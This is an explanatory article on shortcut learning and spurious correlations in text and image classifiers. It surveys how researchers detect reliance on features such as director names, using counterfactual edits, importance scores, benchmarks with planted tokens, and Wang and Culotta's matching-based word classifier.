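# Telling spurious from genuine correlations in trained classifiers with human-annotated examples

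## What counts as a shortcut in a trained classifier

In machine learning, a classifier is a program that assigns each input one of a fixed set of labels. It might mark a film review as positive or negative, an online comment as toxic or harmless, or a photograph as showing a cow or a camel. Developers collect examples, attach the correct label to each, and run a training procedure that adjusts the program's internal numbers until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. The resulting rule can use any property of the inputs that correlated with the labels in those examples, even one that is not real evidence for the label. When a trained classifier relies on a property of that kind, researchers call this a shortcut.

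Wang and Culotta (2020), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, trained a classifier on single sentences from film reviews. Training sets a coefficient for each word in the classifier's vocabulary. The classifier adds up the coefficients of the words in a sentence to get a score *s*, and the formula 1/(1 + e^(−s)) turns that score into a probability that the sentence is positive. Words with large positive coefficients included "enjoyable" and "masterpiece", but also "animated" and "Spielberg". "Seagal" (Steven Seagal, an actor known mostly for martial-arts films) had a more negative coefficient than "failure".

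Steven Spielberg has directed many well-reviewed films, so his name predicts a positive review, as does the word "wonderful". Only "wonderful" expresses praise, but the classifier's calculations don't distinguish between the two. Larger models also mix these kinds of words. *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis* (2023) found that a trained language model placed "Spielberg" among the genuinely positive words in its internal representation.

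A feature is any property of an input that a classifier could use, such as a word, the length of a text or the colour of a background. The standard illustration for images is a thought experiment from *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019), in which most photographs of cows show green pasture and most photographs of camels show desert. A classifier can do well on these photographs by labelling green landscapes "cow" and beige landscapes "camel", but it will fail on a cow standing on a beach. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) had already reported this mistake in a commercial image recogniser. The system labelled a cow in an alpine pasture "cow" with a confidence of 0.99, but its top five labels for cows on a beach included "water" and "seashore" and not "cow".

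### Why an ordinary test does not expose the problem

Developers usually check a classifier on a test set, which is a group of examples they held back from training. They split the collection at random, so the training and test sets contain the same correlations. This check can catch a classifier that has merely memorised its training examples, but not one that relies on "Spielberg", because the name appears with praise in the test reviews too.

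*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the difficulty with a toy example, in which a small neural network was trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons, which were smaller, were always at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules therefore solve the task, based on shape, the number of white pixels, or position, and all three pass a test on pictures from the same source. The network had learned the position rule, but this became apparent only when the researchers moved the shapes and its accuracy fell to chance.

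Splitting data at random is a choice, and it discards information. Arjovsky and colleagues give the example of MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. The original NIST images came from different writers under different conditions, and MNIST's curators shuffled them so that the training and test sets had similar mixes of writers. Comparing groups of writers could have shown which patterns were stable and which were specific to one group.

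Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, show how far results on the two kinds of test can diverge. They planted artificial cues in three text collections (book reviews, news articles and film plots) using three mechanisms, which made nine combinations. Classifiers trained in the ordinary way scored between 0.74 and 0.93 on held-out data from the same source. When the researchers reversed the link between cue and label, the scores ranged from 0.76 down to 0.12. The lowest came from book reviews, where an inserted token had agreed with the label in 70% of one half of the training data and 90% of the other. The same-source score in that case was 0.81, which gave no indication of the drop to 0.12. The test is deliberately harsh, because few real-world correlations reverse completely. For that token, the researchers had also corrupted a fifth of the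 labels so that the genuine evidence in the text would not dominate.

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes two ways a classifier can come to rely on a shortcut. In the first, the shortcut improves the test score. One classifier for skin lesions relied on the surgical ink doctors had used to mark lesions they thought cancerous. The ink reflected the doctors' judgement, which may have drawn on information missing from the photograph, so the best-scoring rule on that data had to use it. In the second, many rules score equally well and training returns one of them more or less arbitrarily. D'Amour and colleagues trained sets of models that differed only in details such as the random seed, the number that fixes a program's random starting point. The models performed equally well on held-out data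 but behaved differently on stress tests, which are evaluations that probe a particular feature or group. In this second case, a developer can choose the better rule without lowering the test score, but needs evidence other than that score to find it.

### Two questions about a feature

Whether "Spielberg" is spurious depends on film reviews and what the labels mean, not on whether a particular classifier relies on it. Much confusion comes from treating these as the same question.

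For the claim about labels, Wang and Culotta use a test that a person can apply. The link between a word and a label is genuine if, all else being equal, one would expect the word to be a determining factor in assigning the label. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, define spuriousness in terms of intervention, so a factor is spurious if changing it would not affect whether the label applies. For example, a positive review stays positive when "Spielberg" is replaced with another director's name. To test the claim about the program, one makes the same edit and checks whether the prediction changes. An edit that changes one feature and leaves the rest as close as possible to the original is called a counterfactual edit.

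For any feature that correlates with the label in the training data, the two answers give four possibilities.

| | The edit changes the classifier's prediction | The edit leaves the prediction as it was |
|---|---|---|
| **The edit changes the correct label** | Genuine and used: "wonderful" becomes "dreadful", and the prediction turns negative | Genuine and ignored: the same edit, but the prediction stays positive |
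| **The edit leaves the correct label as it was** | Spurious and used, a shortcut: a new director's name turns the prediction negative | Spurious and ignored: a new director's name makes no difference |

In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) created clear examples for the shortcut cell. They inserted one actor's name into some positive training reviews and another's into some negative ones, then trained the language model GPT-2 to classify sentiment. When they swapped only the actor's name in the test reviews, accuracy on positive reviews fell from 84% with the original name to 54% with the "negative" actor, and accuracy on negative reviews fell from 70% to 33% with the "positive" one. The planted names appeared in only 0.3% of the training reviews. At 1%, the model misclassified every review that contained the wrong actor, so reliance on a shortcut varies in degree,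 which a four-cell table can't show.

Evidence for the "spurious and ignored" cell comes mostly from natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one sentence, the premise, entails, contradicts or is neutral towards another, the hypothesis. Crowd workers wrote the hypotheses in the main datasets and left tell-tale habits behind. In one of these datasets the word "never" goes with the label "contradiction". Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, collected ten such cues and had a language model rewrite examples to remove each cue while preserving the correct label. Removing them shifted the predictions of BERT, a widely used language model, for nine of the ten. For RoBERTa, a relative of BERT with stronger pretraining, the number was six, and three cues for contradiction that BERT relied on had no reliable effect. Neither model relied on the pairing of "always" or "every"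 in the premise with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis, although the odds of a contradiction were about ten times as high where it occurred. (One could argue that this pairing is fair evidence of a contradiction. Either way, both models ignored it.)

Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, had argued earlier that a cue in the data does not prove that the model relies on it. A classifier that saw only the hypotheses reached 70% accuracy on a standard dataset, even though the label is supposed to depend on the premise too. A RoBERTa model that saw both reached 91%. They then rewrote premises so that the correct label changed while the hypothesis, including any cues in it, stayed the same. The model got between 76% and 90% right for five of the six possible label changes. For the sixth, from neutral to entailment, it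 got only 42% right, which fits poorly with the title's claim that models don't ignore context.

The design rules out a model that reads only the hypothesis, but it can't detect one that attends to the premise and still relies on "never". Only editing the cue itself would show whether a model does this. A follow-up with more tasks and datasets, *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023), concluded that models trained on full inputs may still rely on such cues, depending on the task and the data.

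Classifiers also make errors by ignoring genuine features, though this gets less attention. Kaushik and colleagues paid people to flip the sentiment of film reviews with as few changes as possible, such as by changing "3 stars out of 10" to "8 stars". A neural network trained on the original reviews scored 79.3% on originals and 55.7% on the rewritten ones, a larger drop than BERT's. It often missed changes that any reader would notice, but part of the network's drop probably came from a shortcut, since the rewritten reviews kept their old genre words and the network was sensitive to genre. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018) describes both faults in image classifiers, which can be too sensitive to meaningless changes and not sensitive enough to meaningful ones.

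The answers to both questions depend on what replaces the feature. Replacing "wonderful" with "superb" should change neither the correct label nor a sensible prediction, but that doesn't make "wonderful" spurious. Ravuru and Srivastava tested 13 word features that correlated strongly with the labels of film reviews, using edits that had to preserve the sentiment. None had a significant effect on BERT's predictions. They had expected this because sentiment words express what the label records. An edit that removes one word of praise but preserves the sentiment cannot show whether the classifier relies on praise.

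### Shortcut, spurious correlation and related terms

Researchers use "shortcut" and "spurious correlation" inconsistently. Eshuijs and colleagues treat them as synonyms. Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut as a whole decision rule that does well on test data from the same source as the training data but fails on data that differ systematically. The survey by Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, lists "dataset bias" and "simplicity bias" among the names researchers have used for the problem. Another survey, *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), adds "Clever Hans behaviour", after the horse that seemed to answer questions but was reading the questioner's face.

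The most useful distinction, between spurious correlations and shortcuts, also comes from that second survey. A spurious correlation is a link between a feature and the label that holds in the data but should not count as evidence for the intended task. The intended task is the rule for assigning labels that the developer wants the classifier to learn. A spurious correlation becomes a shortcut when a trained model relies on it. In the table, the whole bottom row is spurious, but only its left-hand cell is a shortcut. The top row holds the genuine correlations, which image researchers often call "core". Writers who use the term "genuine shortcut" mean a correlation that the classifier may properly use, such as the one between "wonderful" and a positive label. The stricter term for this is "genuine correlation".

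A spurious correlation can hold outside the dataset. Cows do live on grass, and water birds do spend more time near water than land birds. Others exist only because of how someone gathered the data, as when all the pictures of one kind of bird carry the same photographer's signature. Both kinds are spurious if the task is to recognise the animal. People disagree about whether one can separate spurious from genuine correlations without naming the task.

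### What goes wrong when nobody sorts the features

The most obvious risk of relying on a shortcut is that the data may change. If Spielberg makes a bad film, a classifier that relies on his name will tend to label reviews of it as positive. Geirhos and colleagues describe a system that detected pneumonia well in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly poorly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token visible on the scan, and to predict pneumonia from that hospital's rate of the disease.

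A drop in accuracy on new data does not show which feature caused it. Beery and colleagues trained a classifier on animal photographs from automatic cameras in the American Southwest. It mislabelled 19% of new pictures from the same locations and 41% of pictures from other locations. The change in background is a likely cause, but it may not be the only one, because lighting and camera type also vary with location. When the researchers cropped the pictures to the animal, the error rate still more than doubled, from 8% at the same locations to 20% at the others. Researchers can attribute the drop to one feature only if they change that feature and keep the others fixed.

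Shortcuts can also affect some groups of people more than others. Comments that mention certain ethnic groups are often toxic because those groups are often harassed, and a classifier that relies on a group's name will flag harmless comments about them. Grunenwald and colleagues studied a related case with short biographies labelled by profession. They arranged the training data so that gender mostly matched the stereotype for each job, then reversed the pattern in the test data. Ordinary classifiers averaged 43% accuracy over ten pairs of professions, which is worse than chance, and scored 8% on attorneys and paralegals.

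Average accuracy on a normal test set hides such failures because a shortcut usually misleads the classifier on only a few examples. Wang and Culotta call these examples the minority group, such as negative sentences that mention Spielberg or positive ones that mention Seagal. Many researchers therefore report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where the classifier does worst. Ravuru and Srivastava reported it for a BERT model that detects toxic comments, grouping the comments by label and by the identity mentioned. The model was right on 92.6% of comments overall and 59.0% in its worst group.

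To form such groups, someone must already suspect the right feature. Wang and Culotta found candidates by having people label a few hundred words as spurious or genuine and training a second classifier on those labels.

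## Finding out which features a classifier relies on

Annotators label features as spurious or genuine, but they can judge only the features they are shown. A text classifier's vocabulary may hold tens of thousands of words, so researchers first select the words that seem to matter. They usually use an importance score, which estimates how much a feature contributes to a prediction. With a poor score, researchers may leave out a word the classifier relies on or waste the annotators' time on one it ignores.

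### Coefficients and edits

In a classifier that adds up word coefficients, like Wang and Culotta's, the coefficient itself can serve as the importance score. Suppose, with invented numbers, that training has given the words in "A dull Spielberg film" these coefficients: −0.6 for "dull", +0.9 for "Spielberg", −0.1 for "film" and 0 for "a". The sum is 0.2, which gives a probability of 0.55, so the classifier labels the sentence positive. Replacing "Spielberg" with "Smith", whose coefficient is 0, lowers the sum to −0.7 and the probability to 0.33, so the label becomes negative. The new sentence is just as unflattering, so the change in label shows that the classifier was using "Spielberg" as a shortcut.

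The same swap changes the probability much less in "A wonderful, moving Spielberg film". If "wonderful" has a coefficient of 1.5 and "moving" 1.2, the probability drops from 0.97 to 0.93 and the label stays positive. The coefficients give the exact change in the sum, but whether the prediction flips also depends on the other words.

Coefficients are least trustworthy for words that appear together. If "Steven" and "Spielberg" always appeared together as "Steven Spielberg" in the reviews, the data could not show which word mattered, and training might give each a coefficient of 0.45. A researcher who kept only words with coefficients above 0.5 would then discard both.

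A classifier of this kind also can't treat "3 out of 10" as a unit. Neural networks such as BERT can, and when a review contains a rating like that, their predictions may depend mostly on it. But they have no single coefficient for each word, so researchers have to estimate a word's importance in other ways.

### Importance scores for neural networks

BERT and GPT-2 are transformers, networks in which each word's representation draws on other words through components called attention heads. For each word, a head assigns weights to the words it can draw on. The weights add up to 1, and the head outputs a weighted sum of vectors computed from those words. Using the weights as importance scores takes little extra computation because the network has already computed them.

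An attention weight only measures how much of a word's content an attention head passes on, and that content may favour neither label. Eshuijs and colleagues therefore multiply each weight by how strongly the word's content favours one label over the other, then add up the results for the heads that most affect the prediction. This score can also mislead, because by the later layers the position of a full stop may have accumulated the sentiment of the whole sentence. The full stop then gets a high score for sentiment that came from other words.

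Other scores use gradients, which measure how fast the output changes as an input changes. A network represents each word as a list of numbers, so the gradient for a word is also a list. To get one score, one can take the gradient's length, which is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. Another option, called gradient × input, is to multiply each number in the gradient by the matching number in the word's list and add up the products.

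Gradients can understate how much an input matters where the output has levelled off, a problem called saturation. Suppose an input *x* runs from 0 to 1 and the output is 1/(1 + e^(−6x)). Raising *x* from 0 to 1 lifts the output from 0.5 to 0.998, but the curve is almost flat at *x* = 1, so the gradient there is only 0.015.

Integrated gradients deal with this by averaging over the whole path. One picks a baseline *b* that stands for missing information, moves from *b* to the real input *x* in *m* small steps, and averages the gradients met on the way:

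IGᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) · (1/m) · Σₖ ∇ᵢ f(b + (k/m)(x − b)), for k = 1 to m

Here *f* is the classifier's output and ∇ᵢ is its gradient with respect to word *i*. In the example, with 0 as the baseline and enough steps, the score is 0.498, which is the full rise in the output. For a whole text, the scores of all the words add up to the difference between the outputs for the text and the baseline. The method's weak point is the choice of baseline, because there is no obvious blank text. The baseline could be all zeros, or a row of the placeholders a network uses for hidden or unknown words.

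LIME scores how important each word in a text is to a classifier's prediction, and it works with any classifier. It makes many copies of the text with random words hidden, records the prediction for each copy, and fits a simple additive model that predicts the classifier's output based on which words remain. That model's coefficients are the importance scores. Many of the copies are broken sentences, unlike anything in the training data.

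Counterfactual edits are the most direct test of reliance. Ravuru and Srivastava subtract the probability of the suspect label for the original text from its probability for the edited text, then check whether the average difference across pairs is reliably below zero. A separate language model checked the edits. In a manual audit of 100 accepted edits, 94 had preserved the correct label.

Even a careful edit can't hold every other property of the text fixed. When several suspect features occurred together, Ravuru and Srivastava removed them together by default, so the measured effect is an upper limit on what any one of them contributes. Edited images have similar problems. *RoentMod*, a system that adds signs of disease to real chest X-rays, produced some images that readers judged unrealistic and others that showed a disease the researchers hadn't requested. They had to remove both kinds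 before measuring anything. Editing can confirm a shortcut that someone already suspects, but it can't reveal new ones.

### Why correlation and importance are weak evidence

Counting which words go with which labels takes less work than examining the classifier, but it can list cues the classifier doesn't use. Training adjusts a model only where this reduces its errors, and a cue may add little when the genuine evidence is already easy to use. That may be why neither BERT nor RoBERTa relied on the strong "always" and "never" cue in NLI.

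Audio classifiers can also rely on spurious features. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) paired target sounds with irrelevant ones in the training recordings. The results suggested that the models had learned the shortcut for four of the five pairings, including birds with wind and applause with laughter, but there was no evidence that they had for dogs with clocks.

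A high importance score is weak evidence that a classifier relies on a feature, because a classifier can respond to something without having learned to connect it with a label. In *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* (2025), researchers planted coughs in the training data of a classifier that recognises emotions in speech. The importance scores located the coughs with an average AUC of 0.92. (AUC is the probability that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.) In the paper's example, the scores also gave the cough some weight for a classifier trained on the original recordings, probably because its training data contained very few coughs and the unfamiliar sound slightly changed its output.

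The data used for the check can also inflate a concept's importance score. *ICON decomposition* (2026) examined skin-cancer classifiers using several scores for human-readable concepts. One common score for a microscope artefact rose as the artefact became more correlated with melanoma in the check data. It reached 12% of the total importance, even where the classifier had not learned to use the artefact.

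### Tests with planted shortcuts

On real data, nobody knows which words a network relies on, so it is hard to tell which score is right. Comparing the scores with the words people mark as evidence doesn't help. If a classifier relies on "Spielberg", a good score should rank that name near the top, though no annotator would mark it as evidence of praise. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that planted shortcuts provide a known answer about the model, which human markings can't.

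In the best-known test of this kind, *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues at Google (2021) added nonsense tokens (words or pieces of words) to three collections of text: short film-review sentences (SST-2), full-length film reviews (IMDB) and Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity. In the simplest version, a single token determined the label. In another, a token determined the label only if a second one was present, and in a third, the order of two tokens determined it. In a post of the same title, Filippova and Ebert (2022) illustrate the third version with "a charming and zeroa fun onea movie", which gets the negative label because "zeroa" comes first. With only one of the two tokens, the sentence keeps its positive label.

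The researchers then checked that the models had learned the rule. On test texts whose labels followed the planted tokens, every model trained on the altered data scored at least 99.7%, while models trained on the original data scored 50%. Accuracy on ordinary test texts hardly changed. The planted tokens therefore had to be the most important tokens in the altered test texts, so a good score should rank them first.

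The measure was precision, which for a two-token shortcut is the share of the two top-ranked tokens that were planted. The table shows the results on the short film-review sentences for BERT and for an LSTM, an older type of network that processes text one token at a time.

| Importance score | LSTM, single token | LSTM, ordered pair | BERT, single token | BERT, ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
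| Gradient (length) | 0.95 | 0.51 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Gradient × input | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| Integrated gradients (placeholder baseline) | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| LIME (3,000 copies) | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.77 |

No method performed best on every test. The plain gradient, which some researchers had dismissed as too crude, was nearly perfect for BERT but found only about half of the ordered pair for the LSTM. Gradient × input did better for the LSTM than for BERT. For the LSTM, it was also perfect on the easiest test, single tokens, in all three collections, but its precision fell to 0.35 when a token mattered only in combination with other tokens and the reviews were long.

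Small settings mattered as much as the choice of method. Averaging BERT's gradient instead of taking its length cut precision to between 0.34 and 0.46. For integrated gradients, replacing the hidden-word placeholder with the one that pads out short texts took the ordered-pair result from 0.71 to 0.14, whereas using 1,000 steps instead of 100 made little difference. In an ordinary film-review sentence, the word "eastwood" got the highest score from the gradient, the lowest from gradient × input and a middling one from integrated gradients. A developer who suspected that the classifier relied on Clint Eastwood's name could find support for either answer. (All these figures come from one training run per model, so small gaps between methods mean little.)

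Nonsense tokens that always determine the label are easier to find than most real shortcuts. Eshuijs and colleagues planted actors' names in reviews, which are closer to real shortcuts. A name that appeared in only 0.1% of the training reviews, and matched its label in 80% of them, still lowered the model's accuracy by 4 points on reviews that contained the name but had the opposite label. LIME and the researchers' own attention-based score separated planted names from random names better than integrated gradients did. Their score needs one pass through the network for each text, while LIME needed 3,000, so theirs is more practical for scoring a whole training set.

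All these scores describe one text at a time. Zhang, Setty and colleagues (2024), in *DISCO*, looked instead for rules that hold across a dataset, such as "if a review contains 'this book', the model predicts positive". DISCO first collects the word sequences that occur often in the training data. It keeps those that correlate strongly with the model's predictions, according to a measure that runs from −1 (never together) to 1 (always together):

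log(P(y | s) / P(y)) / −log P(s, y)

Here *s* is the sequence and *y* the predicted label. DISCO then places each surviving sequence in other contexts from the dataset, choosing ones that the model is undecided about on their own. If the average probability of *y* stays above 0.7, DISCO counts the sequence as a cause of the prediction.

On the short film-review sentences, 67 sequences correlated strongly with the model's predictions, but only 17 passed this last check. Even a correlation with the predictions, rather than with the labels in the data, doesn't show that the model relies on a phrase, because the phrase may just tend to appear near praise. The check removed a much smaller share of sequences in other collections. For a second set of film reviews, 154 of 228 passed, and for MultiRC, a reading-comprehension dataset, 127 of 130 did.

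Zhang and colleagues also planted phrases such as "one two three four" at the start of training texts. They varied how many texts contained a phrase (20% or 80%) and how often the phrase appeared with its main label (60% or 90%). DISCO found every planted phrase in MultiRC. When both percentages were at the higher setting, it also succeeded on all the other collections except SST-2. A strong link between a phrase and one label helped DISCO more than the phrase's frequency did.

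The misses are hard to interpret. Bastings and colleagues tested separately whether their models followed the planted rule, but Zhang and colleagues relied on how well DISCO's rules agreed with other explanations. A missing phrase could therefore be one that DISCO overlooked or one that the model never used. The altered contexts are also often garbled, as in "the cinematography and general beauty of this part 't seem to breathtaking", and a model may respond differently to real reviews.

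### Spotting a shortcut without being told about it

In all these tests, the researchers knew which signal they had planted, but a developer usually doesn't know which spurious signals to look for. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked whether explanations of a finished model help a developer who lacks that knowledge. They used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dog breeds, and planted a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background in the pictures of a single class.

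To confirm that a model relied on the signal, they added it to images that lacked it and that the model did not already assign to the planted class, then counted how many switched to that class. They considered a model reliant on the signal if more than 85% of the images switched, and normal if fewer than 10% did.

Heatmaps, which colour each part of an image by its importance score, usually highlighted the tag and the stripes when the image contained them. They did poorly on the blur and also raised false alarms. For dog breeds, the researchers compared each heatmap with an ideal one that highlighted only the tag, on a scale where 1 means identical. Models that relied on the tag scored between 0.71 and 0.88, depending on the method, but normal models scored between 0.73 and 0.81. These scores suggest that a highlighted tag is weak evidence that the model uses it.

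Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. The scale ran from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Only some participants had been told about possible spurious signals. The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation shown | Not told, normal model | Not told, shortcut model | Told, normal model | Told, shortcut model |
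|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, only predictions | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heatmap | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Scores for named concepts | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who knew about the signals and saw scores for named concepts, including the signal, rated the shortcut model below the midpoint. People who had not been told about the signals never clearly rejected it, but heatmaps and concept scores did lower their median rating of it from 4 to 3, while the normal model's stayed at 4. This drop is a reason for doubt, but probably not enough to stop a deployment.

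Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, object to how Adebayo and colleagues compared heatmaps. In a toy example, heatmaps of pure noise scored 0.965 and perfect ones scored 1.000, so a high similarity score means little. The false-alarm figures for dog breeds therefore deserve some caution too.

Cardozo and colleagues replaced the human viewer with a classifier. For each planted signal, they trained 100 models that relied on it and 100 that did not, then trained the classifier to tell the two groups apart using only their explanations. On models not used in its training, the classifier was right 72% to 83% of the time with heatmaps and 80% to 89% with influential training images, compared with 50% for guessing. With heatmaps for images of the affected class that did not contain the signal, it was still right 84% to 90% of the time. The explanations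 therefore contain information about the shortcut that people often can't see. But the classifier was trained on 140 models already known to rely or not rely on the same planted signal, and a developer who has only one model and doesn't suspect a shortcut would have no comparable training data.

An exercise in the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) adds a small white square to the corner of every training picture of a car. On test pictures without the square, Grad-CAM, a method that draws coarse heatmaps, still peaked in that corner 92% of the time, and a simple gradient map did so 56% of the time. A peak over an empty corner should raise suspicion. The book adds that such tools work only for people who know to check, and a hospital tag or a blurred background can be much harder to notice.

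Other recent studies give little reason to expect that people will notice unaided which features a classifier relies on. Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, showed 83 people the decisions of a program that predicted that Black men would fail the bar exam and that everyone else would pass. Nobody fully worked out the rule. Those who saw the most additional information, all of it accurate but irrelevant, agreed with the program 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% for the rest. The researchers deliberately withheld importance scores, which would have revealed the rule, so the study shows the harm in uninformative explanations but doesn't test informative ones. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) also found that people who saw uninformative explanations became worse at predicting an image classifier's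 decisions. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) still describes detecting spurious correlations as a significant challenge for current methods.

### What never reaches the list

Every method for listing the features a classifier might rely on limits in advance which features can be listed. Scores for single words can't measure the effect of a text's length or the overlap between two sentences. Concept scores cover only the concepts someone has named. Ravuru and Srivastava require each candidate feature to be a short program that returns true or false for a text, which excludes topic and style.

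The cut-off in the ranking excludes more features. When Ravuru and Srivastava ranked single words by how strongly they were associated with the "toxic" label, the top ten were all insults. None named any of the eight identity groups in the dataset, although toxicity classifiers often misclassify harmless comments that mention such groups. An annotator would have approved all ten words as genuine evidence.

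For full-length film reviews, DISCO was set to consider only sequences of four to ten tokens that occurred in at least 20 reviews. "Spielberg" on its own is too short, so annotators could not have marked it as spurious even if a model relied on it heavily.

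## Training a classifier on words that people have labelled

Once the strongest words are listed, someone has to label each one as spurious or genuine. Wang and Culotta asked whether people could label some of the words and leave the rest to a program. The program needs more information than the correlation between a word and a class, because every listed word has a strong one, and a spurious word can have a stronger correlation than a genuine one. *Revealing the Limitations of Exploiting Causal Effects to Resolve Linguistic Spurious Correlations* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) mentions a collection of film reviews in which "and" correlates more strongly with positive reviews than "excellent" does.

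Wang and Culotta's solution was a second classifier, which takes a word as its input and returns the probability that the word is spurious. This word classifier is separate from the text classifier, which labels the reviews or comments. The procedure has five steps:

1. Train a text classifier on labelled sentences.
2. List the words with the largest coefficients. Wang and Culotta kept words whose coefficient was at least 1 in size, or 0.7 for a dataset of tweets.
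3. Compute a set of measurements for each word, mostly by comparing sentences that contain it with similar sentences that don't.
4. Have people label some of the words as spurious or genuine, and train the word classifier on those labels and measurements.
5. Use the word classifier to score the remaining words.

In step 4, the annotators judge whether each word should be a determining factor in the label, all else being equal. The word classifier is trained on their answers but not on the reasoning behind them, so the measurements in step 3 have to capture that reasoning.

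### Matching sentences to estimate a word's effect

Applying the test directly would mean replacing the word in every sentence that contains it and asking a person to label the results, which would take far too long for hundreds of words and thousands of sentences. Wang and Culotta instead used matching, a technique for estimating causal effects without an experiment. A medical researcher, for example, might compare each patient who took a drug with a similar patient who didn't. For text, the word corresponds to the drug, and the sentence's label corresponds to the patient's outcome.

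Suppose a word *w* appears in a sentence *s*. The program removes *w* and keeps up to five words on each side. It uses BERT to turn this context into a vector, then looks for the most similar context among sentences that don't contain *w*, also with one word removed. Similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. The sentence with the best match is called *s*\*, and it can have either label.

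The average treatment effect of the word is the average difference in label between the sentences that contain it and their matches:

τ_w = (1/N) · Σ (y_s − y_s\*), summed over the N sentences that contain *w*

A positive sentence has the label *y* = 1 and a negative one has *y* = −1, so each pair adds 2, 0 or −2 to the sum. In one of the paper's examples, the program matched "it's refreshing to see a movie that", from a positive sentence, with "it's rare to see a movie that", from a negative one. This pair adds 1 − (−1) = 2. The program also matched "smoothly under the direction of Spielberg" with "it works under the direction of Kevin". Both come from positive sentences, so this pair adds 1 − 1 = 0.

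The averages require more pairs. Suppose each of the two words appears in ten sentences, nine positive and one negative (these numbers are invented). The words correlate equally with the label, but their matches can still distinguish them.

| Type of pair | Contribution of each pair | Pairs for "refreshing" | Pairs for "Spielberg" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive sentence, negative match | 2 | 6 | 2 |
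| Positive sentence, positive match | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Negative sentence, positive match | −2 | 1 | 1 |
| **Average treatment effect** | | **1.0** | **0.2** |

### Why the quality of the match matters

This calculation depends on finding good matches. If nothing in the dataset resembles the sentences about Spielberg, their closest matches are nearly random. Wang and Culotta's datasets contain equal numbers of each label, so the labels of random matches average out to 0. The treatment effect is then the average label of the sentences that mention Spielberg, which is (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8 in the invented example. This average measures only the correlation that the treatment effect was supposed to improve on.

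Some of the matches in the paper are poor. For example, the program paired "charting the rise of hip-hop culture in general" with "hip-hop has a history, and it's a metaphor". Wang and Culotta plotted eight strong words from film reviews, including "enjoyable", "boring", "Spielberg" and "Seagal", and reported that the words had very similar estimated treatment effects. The genuine words seemed to differ from the spurious ones in how closely their matched contexts resembled the originals.

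They reason that if a word is reliable evidence for a label, it should be possible to find a very similar sentence that lacks the word and has the opposite label. But match quality may also partly reflect the kind of phrase a word appears in. Words of praise and blame often appear in stock phrases such as "it's … to see a movie that", which many other words fit, while names and topics tend to appear in more unusual contexts. To that extent, match quality could still help to predict what an annotator would say about the word, but it wouldn't be evidence about the word's effect on the label.

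The word classifier therefore receives several measurements besides the basic treatment effect:

- the average similarity of all the word's matches, the similarity of the five closest, and the maximum and standard deviation
- the similarity of the closest positive sentence and of the closest negative one
- the treatment effect weighted by similarity, and the effect computed from only the five closest matches
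- the word's coefficient in the text classifier
- several summaries of how BERT's numbers differ between the original and matched sentences.

The word classifier is a logistic regression, the same kind of additive model as the text classifier. Wang and Culotta rescaled the measurements to have the same spread, so the coefficients are roughly comparable. For film reviews, the coefficient was 1.3 for average similarity and 0.8 for the average treatment effect. The differences in BERT's numbers mattered less. The word classifier was less accurate when it used only the treatment effects.

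### How well the word classifier sorted words

Wang and Culotta tested the method on four datasets. Two were for classifying sentiment, one with 10,662 sentences from film reviews and the other with 20,232 from reviews of Kindle books. The other two were for classifying toxicity, one with 15,216 sentences from Wikipedia discussion pages and the other with 6,774 tweets. In the toxicity datasets, they considered only words associated with the toxic label. Two annotators labelled the words and agreed on 96% of them.

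To score the word classifier within a dataset, the researchers divided the labelled words into ten parts and tested it on each part after training it on the other nine. They also trained it on one dataset and tested it on the other dataset for the same task. The table gives the AUC for both tests.

| Dataset | Spurious words | Genuine words | Total | AUC, trained on the same dataset | AUC, trained on the related dataset |
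|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 90 | 174 | 264 | 0.776 | 0.741 |
| Kindle reviews | 119 | 100 | 219 | 0.657 | 0.699 |
| Wikipedia comments | 40 | 73 | 113 | 0.823 | 0.726 |
| Tweets | 72 | 45 | 117 | 0.686 | 0.744 |

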